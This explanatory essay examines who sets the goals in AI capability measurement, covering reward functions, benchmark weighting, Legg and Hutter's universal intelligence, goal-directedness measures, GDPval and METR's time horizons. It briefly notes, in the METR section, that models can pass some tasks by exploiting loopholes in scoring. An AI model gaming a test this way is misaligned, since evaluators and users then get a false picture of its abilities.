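# Who chooses the goals when AI capability is measured

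## What does it mean to measure capability relative to a goal?

AI capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. A tester gives the system a set of problems, records how often it succeeds and usually summarizes the results as a single number, which developers, buyers and governments use to compare systems. In almost every test, someone decides what counts as success before the system starts. For example, a programming test counts code that passes the tester's checks, and a chess rating counts games won. A goal-relative metric is a score for how well a system reaches goals that someone fixed before the test.

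Theorists of machine intelligence have mostly started by defining it in terms of goals. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2005) surveyed expert definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they later turned into a formula. The definition does not specify whose goals these are.

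### Agents, environments and rewards

Researchers usually describe such tests in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives information from. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given what it has seen so far, and it may involve chance. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, to show how far the agent has met a goal.

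*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates these terms with a game. In each round, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guessing strategy is the policy, and the coins and payout rule together are the environment. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while a player who always guesses "none" earns 25 cents. Suppose the game pays a dollar for wrong guesses instead. The first player still averages 50 cents a round, but the second now averages 75. The players' ranking has reversed because someone changed the reward function, even though the coins and the players' strategies stayed the same.

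Legg and Hutter put the goal into a reward for practical reasons. An agent with a built-in goal can pursue only that goal, and explaining a goal in words works only if the agent understands language. A reward signal avoids both problems, as treats do when a trainer teaches a dog a trick. It also means that whoever designs the environment sets the goal, even when researchers train one agent to pursue many goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version of this multi-goal problem, in which engineers define all the goals beforehand and supply a reward function for each.

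Even with a fixed reward function, the tester must still decide how long to keep counting rewards. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that collects a reward of 0.9 every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then collects 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. A tester who stops at round 100 has in effect chosen a different goal from one who stops at round 1,000.

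### The parts of a benchmark

Most published capability scores come from benchmarks, which are shared tests that let many groups compare their systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a research community adopts as standing for some task or ability. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, separate out a further element, the criterion for summarising performance across tasks. That gives three parts: the tasks, a scoring rule for each task, and a goal weighting, meaning the share that each goal or task has in the total. For a benchmark that adds up its results, the total is

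total score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the score on one task, each w is that task's weight, and the weights sum to 1.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is a current example that shows all three parts on one page. It explains how the firm, which tests AI models, computes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. Within knowledge work, simulated business projects count for 15% of the whole index, and a test of answering questions from long PDF documents counts for 5%. So the firm has decided that the business projects matter three times as much as the document test.

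The scoring rules involve the same sort of decisions. One of the nine evaluations asks models to automate office workflows, and a model that breaks any of a task's "guardrails" scores zero on that task, however many objectives it completes. In a test of factual knowledge, correct answers count for 10% of the index and avoiding made-up answers counts for 5%. A hospital choosing a model might well want to reverse those weights.

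Many benchmarks take a plain average, which implicitly gives each of n tasks a weight of 1/n. If the designer adds a second task almost identical to an existing one, the skill that both require counts twice. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, a 2025 paper on this kind of redundancy, points out that there is no prior reason to treat tasks equally, as there is with voters in an election, so the benchmark's creator may weight them at will.

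### Who may choose the goal

Three parties can choose a goal: the evaluator, who designs the test; the principal, which is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts; and the system itself.

A landscaping agency might test its gardeners by timing them as they plant a hedge, and a homeowner might then hire one of them. Here the agency is the evaluator, the homeowner is the principal, and the gardener corresponds to the AI system. If the homeowner mostly wants help growing tomatoes, the test result may be accurate but of little use, because the evaluator and the principal had different goals. This gap is hard to spot in an AI benchmark because the evaluator normally writes the instructions and so acts as the principal too.

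Suppose the homeowner goes away for a week and leaves a note that says "Please look after the tomatoes." The homeowner wants the plants watered and the ripe fruit left on the vine for a party on Saturday, but the note mentions neither. A gardener who works this out from the weather and the party invitation on the fridge is doing goal inference. Goal inference means working out a goal that someone else has fixed but not stated, so the gardener's answer is correct only if it matches what the homeowner wants.

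The homeowner might instead leave a note listing three jobs (weeding the beds, mending the gate and pruning the roses) and explaining that there will be time for only one. A gardener who decides to mend the gate has performed goal selection, choosing which of several available goals to pursue. If the homeowner privately had a favourite, the gardener could try to infer it, as in the earlier problem. If the homeowner had no preference, judging the choice requires some other standard, such as the value of each job or the gardener's chance of finishing it.

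With no note, the gardener might notice that rain from a broken gutter is flooding one bed while another dries out, and decide to build a barrel to collect the water. This is goal generation, which means producing goals that were not on any list. Colas and colleagues define a goal in reinforcement learning as a pair: a compact representation of the thing aimed at, and a function that measures progress towards it. By that definition, "do something about the water" is only half a goal, because the gardener also needs a way to tell when the job is done, such as checking that both beds stay moist through a dry week.

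In software, whether an agent receives goals or sets them depends on where the reward function is. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) places it in the environment for classical reinforcement learning. For an autotelic agent, one that sets its own goals and learns to reach them, the reward function is inside the agent, as is a mechanism for drawing goals from a space of possible ones. Engineers still build that mechanism, and training shapes what any system prefers, so saying that a system chose a goal means only that neither an evaluator nor a principal had fixed the goal for that occasion.

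### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do when the choice is left to it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

The distinction has become common in AI policy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats a system's propensity to use its dangerous capabilities as necessary evidence for judging how likely harm is. The European Union's code of practice requires AI providers to examine sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to make things up, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

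The two also behave differently as quantities. More of a capability never hurts, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a statistical model. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of success on an item is

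P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's level of ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The formula for a propensity multiplies two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescales the product so that its peak is 1. Success is then likely only between the two limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve has no effect and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

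One illustration offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of several scales like this one between caution and recklessness. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends the approach to more traits.

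This improves on counting correct answers but still depends on the evaluator's goals. The $30 gamble is the right choice for someone who wants the highest average payout, while someone who needs exactly $10 for the bus home should take the sure thing. The band of "ideal" risk aversion therefore depends on what the evaluator decides the money is for.

A measure of effort also depends on a chosen goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They first test a model on the separate skills a task needs, then calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. Goal-directedness is the model's actual gain over random behaviour, divided by the gain that full use of its skills would bring. Suppose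 that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, that full use of a model's measuring skill would give 18 cm, and that the model actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements before building. A low benchmark score can thus reflect low effort as well as missing skill. But the "given" goal came from the experimenters, who asked for the tower, so the measure does not show what a model would build if nobody had asked.

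Under these definitions, a system's choice of goal when nobody assigns one is a propensity. Picking the most worthwhile goal on request looks more like a capability, because a system can try to do it and fail.

### Two agents and three goals

Suppose agent A succeeds at three goals with probability 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and agent B succeeds at the same goals with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. If a goal-relative metric takes a weighted average of these probabilities, an evaluator who puts most of the weight on the first goal will score A higher, while one who puts most of it on the second will score B higher.

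| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

For the first evaluator, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.66, and A wins comfortably. For the second, B wins by a slightly wider margin. Neither evaluator has made a mistake; they are comparing the same agents with different weights. A third evaluator who takes a plain average gets 0.50 for A and 0.53 for B, so even this seemingly neutral weighting favours B.

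Subtracting B's total from A's leaves 0.4w₁ − 0.4w₂ − 0.1w₃, so A leads whenever the first weight exceeds the second by more than a quarter of the third. If the third weight stays at 0.2, A needs a first weight above 0.425. The evaluator's choice of weights decides the order of two systems only when each is better than the other at something. An agent that succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would never trail A or B, whatever the weights.

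The six probabilities describe what happens once an agent has been given a goal, so none of these totals shows which goal either agent would choose on its own. Agent A could always pursue goal 1, where it is strong, or keep returning to goal 2 and failing, and its probabilities would be the same.

The question of who chooses the goals therefore has two parts. The first is whether the metrics hide the evaluator's choice of goals. Publishing the tasks, scoring rules and weights largely addresses this, since anyone with the separate scores can then recompute the total using their own weights. The second is whether the metrics hide the system's ability to choose goals, which publishing these details can't reveal. Artificial Analysis publishes every weight in its index, but all nine evaluations give the model its task, so no reweighting of them would show how well it chooses one.

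## Where do formal measures of intelligence get their goals?

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to pick some tasks and leave out others. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of machine intelligence that avoided this choice, so they included every environment that a computer could simulate. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all of these environments and μ stands for each one in turn. This has the same structure as a benchmark total: V is the agent's score in an environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is that environment's weight.

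### The formula term by term

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can never exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite. This also builds a balance between early and late rewards into each environment, so the evaluator does not have to set one. Environments must also be computable, which means that some program can calculate the probability of whatever happens next. Chess qualifies, as does the physical universe as far as anyone knows, and so do infinitely many games of no interest to people.

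Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. An environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million.

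The formula favours simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the accepted answer on intelligence tests, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which the formula weights most heavily.

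In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) doubts that short programs should get more weight when they serve as questions, even though they make better answers. Longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes that the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, because infinitely many of them have to add up to a finite total.

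The resulting ranking looks sensible for simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A basic learner that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, would score highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition, and using it as a test would require approximations.

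### The goal is part of the environment

One version of the coin-guessing game rewards right guesses and the other rewards wrong ones. Because rewards come from the environment, the two versions count as separate environments, each with its own term in the sum. The formula therefore covers an enormous range of goals without listing any.

The formula also gives more weight to goals that a shorter program can state. If two versions of the same world differ only in their reward function, and the second function takes 20 more bits to write, the second version gets about a millionth of the weight. A reward for pressing the same button forever takes very little code, while a reward for keeping a patient healthy takes a great deal, so the formula gives far more weight to pressing the button. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to which patterns a learner should expect, but it is much harder to justify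 as a measure of how much a goal matters.

Nobody tells an agent in this framework what earns reward, so it has to find out, which is a form of goal inference. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, as in animal experiments, a low score may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was. (Agents also have to work out the goal in ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark of games without instructions.) The agent may have to choose intermediate goals too, such as winning a pawn before attacking the king. The formula counts these choices only through the reward they eventually bring, and it has no term for choosing which reward to pursue.

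Legg and Hutter considered placing the source of reward outside the environment. They point out that the universe has no built-in notion of reward, and that people interpret signals as reward or pain internally, as when they touch something hot. But an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the world. For convenience, they include this system in the environment. Separating it would have made the goals easier to see, but someone would still have had to specify them.

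### What changes with the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends only weakly on the reference machine. A second machine can run the first machine's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any value of K. For a program of a million bits, a translator of 100 bits hardly matters. But the formula puts K in an exponent, so a one-bit change in K doubles or halves a weight.

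Suppose one machine needs 2 bits to describe environment 1 and 3 bits to describe environment 2, giving them weights of 0.25 and 0.125. On another machine, the lengths are swapped. Two agents, X and Y, do equally well in all other environments.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Total with weights 0.25, 0.125 | Total with weights 0.125, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
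| Agent Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1875 | 0.2625 |

X is more intelligent on the first machine and Y on the second. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, so they suggested using only simple reference machines, and they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents. Yet they also call the measure objective because it involves no subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with a ranking that can depend on the choice of machine.

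Hibbard showed that the choice of reference machine can make every agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. The machine is built so that the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. Every other useful program must begin with a long string of zeros. With more than ten zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than a thousandth, so every agent's score is half its expected reward in the chosen environment, give or take a thousandth. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

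Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a set of more general results (this is the same Hutter who helped to devise the measure). They work with a close variant in which later rewards count for less and all scores lie between 0 and 1. Their main tool is what they call a dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Then put nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and pays zero forever once it deviates. An AIXI built on these weights will stick to the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. From this and similar constructions they prove that, for any margin ε, however small:

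- Whatever version of the measure an evaluator uses, there is an AIXI, built on different weights, that scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any given AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

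They also show that if only a fixed number of steps count, there is a version on which all policies tie for first place.

In the proof of the second result, Leike and Hutter look at the first action that the given AIXI takes. They construct an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other, and give it a weight of 1 − ε. In effect, the goal is to take a different first action from AIXI. Because each environment includes its reward function, whoever picks the reference machine also picks which goals matter.

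One way to compare agents without weights is to count one as better only if it does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. Across all computable environments, no agent is better than another by this standard. Leike and Hutter prove this by finding a point where two policies would act differently, then constructing an environment that leads to that point and afterwards rewards only agents that act as the first policy does. The same construction works for any policy, however foolish.

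These proofs show only that bad reference machines exist. Two ordinary programming languages might still rank real AI systems the same way, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory test for naturalness. One proposed test requires that the new machine and some trusted machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. The dogmatic prior would also pass half of this test fairly easily, because making AIXI obey down to an expected reward of 0.001 takes a rigged machine that needs at most 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

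### Why equal weights do not help

Giving all goals equal weight, which might seem fairer than weighting them by simplicity, can give every agent the same score. Hibbard proved this for a finite version of the measure, in which each environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states and all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. If no machine ever returns to an earlier state during the test, every agent's score is the average of the possible reward values.

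For example, suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, and each choice gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: neither choice is rewarded, only left is, only right is, or both are. Across these, an agent that goes left gets 0, 1, 0 and 1, and an agent that goes right gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, so both average 0.5. In longer games, for every environment that gives a high reward for some action in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives a low reward for that action in that state. An agent cannot tell the two environments apart beforehand, and since the state never recurs, it cannot use what it learns there.

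This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition about states, because its entropy keeps increasing and it never returns to exactly the same state. People can still learn because similar situations tend to have similar outcomes, but weighting all environments equally removes that regularity.

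An evaluator who weighted every combination of world and goal equally would find no differences in intelligence. To get a useful ranking, someone has to decide that some combinations count more than others. Hibbard suggests generating environments from programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length, so that the tests resemble the physical world.

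### Listing the goals separately

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure that states the choice of goals openly. Goertzel wanted to capture the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for certain environments and goals. The measure, pragmatic general intelligence, is

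Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V(π, μ, g, T).

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. T is a stretch of time, τ is 1 if the length of T makes sense for the goal and 0 otherwise, and V is the reward the agent can expect for goal g over T. In Goertzel's version, from *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a goal is a function that converts the history of events into rewards, and the agent receives the current goal as an input.

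Suppose the coin-guessing game is the only environment and has two goals, "guess right" with a γ of 0.9 and "guess wrong" with a γ of 0.1. The player who always says "one" still averages 50 cents, while the one who always says "none" averages 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 75 = 30 cents. A third player, who says "one" when the goal is to guess right and "none" when it is to guess wrong, averages 52.5 cents. If the two weights are swapped, the three players average 50, 70 and 72.5 cents.

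The player who adapts to the goal wins both times, and the other two swap ranks. The evaluator chooses ν and γ, and anyone who disagrees with those choices can substitute their own. But the definition doesn't specify where γ should come from, and the agent still pursues whatever goal it is given. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, touches on the first problem. It suggests averaging over possible goals so that an evaluator could assess an agent without knowing its goal, but the average would be weighted by the goals' complexity, which would bring back the reference machine.

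Goertzel also proposed an "efficient" version that divides each result by the computing resources the agent used. Legg and Hutter had already rejected this idea, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. A company paying for the computing time might still prefer the efficient version.

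### Choosing tasks that matter to people

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. The score is the average, over all tasks in a chosen scope, of

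ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E).

The sum runs over the possible courses of training that bring the system to a passing level of skill, θ. The probability of each course is p, and the value of reaching θ is ω. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is high when the simplest solution that fits the training examples would need a lot of rewriting to pass the test. P measures how much relevant information the system had at the start, and E how much it took in during training.

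Suppose two systems always pass the same test, with ω and θ both equal to 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with P = 0.1. The first needs an experience of 0.2 to pass, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. They end up equally skilled, but the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion involves only that. The goals depend on the definition's scope, θ and ω, all of which the evaluator sets. Chollet openly calls θ a subjective threshold and ω the definition's "subjective frame of reference". An evaluator interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. Chollet thinks some such frame is unavoidable and disagrees with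 Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. Chollet's position seems stronger, given Leike and Hutter's results.

The formalism assumes that a system's goal is to produce programs that perform well on the task, and Chollet writes that it does "not attempt to model why" the system should pursue that goal. Yet Chollet notes that children's education is often driven by curiosity and includes games and knowledge with no obvious use at the time. A ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most candy would be badly prepared for later life. Children's play involves choosing goals. The formula, however, counts what a system learned before the task as prior information, which goes in the denominator, so the system gets no separate credit for having chosen useful things to learn.

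### Reading the goal off behaviour

All of these measures need someone to supply goals before scoring starts. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, another LessWrong post, notes that for some goals a very simple agent is already optimal, so a perfect score need not indicate intelligence. The post suggests that it might make sense to judge an agent without specifying its goal in advance. An evaluator could instead watch what the agent does and work out which goal would explain it.

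*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much assuming a particular goal improves those predictions.

Their running example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that the mouse gets +1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything more than the goal. They then choose the level that best predicts the real mouse, which here is the model that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability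 it gives to the mouse's actual moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin flip would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

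The evaluator supplies either a goal or a class of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such a case, the evaluator can specify a class of goals, and the score comes from the goal that best predicts the system's behavior. This comes closer to discovering the system's goal, but it can't identify a goal outside the class.

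*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. One objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves, so they get the same score. Another objection is that the method treats the agent as acting alone. When two mice compete for the cheese, each has to allow for what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The first objection seems to rule out using the measure to identify exactly which goal a system has. It is a weaker objection to the measure's original purpose of estimating how strongly a system pursues a given goal.

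A class that contains every possible goal would fail for a different reason. Whatever a system does, there is a reward function that pays for doing exactly that, so every system would be perfectly directed at something. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence deals with this by requiring the goal to be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some goal and some set of beliefs for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

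length of policy ≥ length of goal + cost of beliefs + g.

The goal and the policy are each measured by the length of the shortest program that describes them, and the beliefs by how far they depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments. If the goal takes 100 bits, the beliefs take another 20, and the shortest policy that does as well takes 500, then g is 500 − 120 = 380. Rewarding whatever the system does no longer works as a trick, because a description of that reward function has to include the whole policy, which leaves g at about zero.

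In Kosoy's definition, neither the evaluator nor a principal picks the goal. The theorist chooses the language for writing programs. Changing that language shifts g by at most a constant, although two agents whose values differ by less than the constant could still swap ranks. Changing the reference machine, by contrast, can reverse the universal intelligence ranking. Two different goals can make the same policy optimal, so even a very high g may not be enough to identify the system's goal. g also doesn't depend on whether the goal is worthwhile, which fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

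### Agents that need no outside reward

A theorist can also replace reward with a quantity that an agent can calculate for itself in any environment. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for instance, try to learn as much as possible about the world they are in. If a sealed box is equally likely to contain a red ball or a blue one, opening it provides one bit of information, and opening it again provides none. Orseau's first agents were for worlds without chance. In 2013, he, Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined an agent for worlds with chance. It values only what it learns about how the world works, so it has no reason to keep watching tosses of a coin it knows is fair.

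Such agents address a weakness that Leike and Hutter identify in AIXI, which explores too little and so may never correct misleading initial weights. Leike and Hutter point to Lattimore's BayesExp, a policy that adds exploration. In every computable environment, the average gap between its expected reward and the best still available shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. It could also close this gap by falling into a trap it cannot escape, because the best reward still available there may be close to zero.

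Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much influence an agent has over what it will later observe. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry to its own sensors over a set number of steps. When actions have predictable results, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce and detect. For example, a robot on a grid might be able to stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, for about 1.6 bits, and in a locked box it has no empowerment. A robot that maximised empowerment would leave the corner without anyone rewarding it.

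An evaluator could rank agents by how much they learn or how many options they keep open, without writing a reward function for each environment. But the theorist would still have chosen knowledge or influence as the goal. A knowledge-seeking agent also needs initial beliefs, which determine what it expects to find informative. For empowerment, the designer chooses the actions, the sensors and the number of steps. Adding a light switch and a light sensor to the robot in the open raises its empowerment to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Removing the sensor lowers it back to 2.3 bits, although the switch still works.

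## Who picks the tasks in AI benchmarks, and does the choice change the results?

With all the formal measures, someone still had to choose the goals. Benchmark designers choose them by listing tasks, usually in several stages, each run by different people. One of the best-documented examples is GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work.

### From economic statistics to 1,320 tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages, usually five, provided the work was mostly digital. To check this, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label the tasks that a government database lists for each occupation. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, a threshold OpenAI calls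 "a starting point".

People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations then wrote the tasks. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of the applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. OpenAI's models flagged possible problems, including tasks that seemed too simple, and human experts reviewed every task at least three times.

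The designers excluded manual labour, along with tasks that involve extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Human experts did the original grading by comparing unlabelled work from people and AI models. OpenAI also built an automatic grader for the 220 tasks it made public, but marked 12 of them as ungradable. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Its results therefore cover slightly less programming and audio work than the experts included.

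The full set has 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, so every occupation counts equally, even though OpenAI chose the occupations by total wages. Audio and video technicians count as much as software developers, although far more Americans write software for a living.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated each task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the typical hourly wage. The values range from $8.53 to $32,028.70 and average $391.44. A test of economic value could reasonably weight the tasks by these amounts. The most valuable task would then count as much as 82 average ones, or about 6% of the total. The models would probably score lower, because they did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

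The scoring rule also affected which model ranked first. In the original comparison, Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, did best, matching or beating the human expert's work 47.6% of the time. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. A client who needs correct figures more than attractive slides might have preferred GPT-5.

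Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a version in current use, keeps the 220 public tasks but replaces the human judges with a panel of AI models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an earlier version with the same tasks 20% of its Intelligence Index, the largest share of any test. Within months, version 5.0.1 of the index had dropped GDPval.

### New tasks, new time horizons

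Another widely used measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

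Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs them to be self-contained, with results that a program can check. Automatic grading rules out a lot of work from the start. It also seems to make the models look more capable, since METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

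In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The removals and updates mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting a loophole. METR then estimated the horizons again, with these results for four of the models:

| | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
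|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

The seven models for which METR lists both estimates stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. The estimated time for horizons to double, counting only models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. Extending the two trends for several years would produce very different forecasts.

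The tasks don't account for all of this, because METR also changed the software that runs its tests and the estimates are noisy. The plausible range for GPT-5's new horizon, for example, is 117 to 480 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the new task set and random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a "natural consequence" of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

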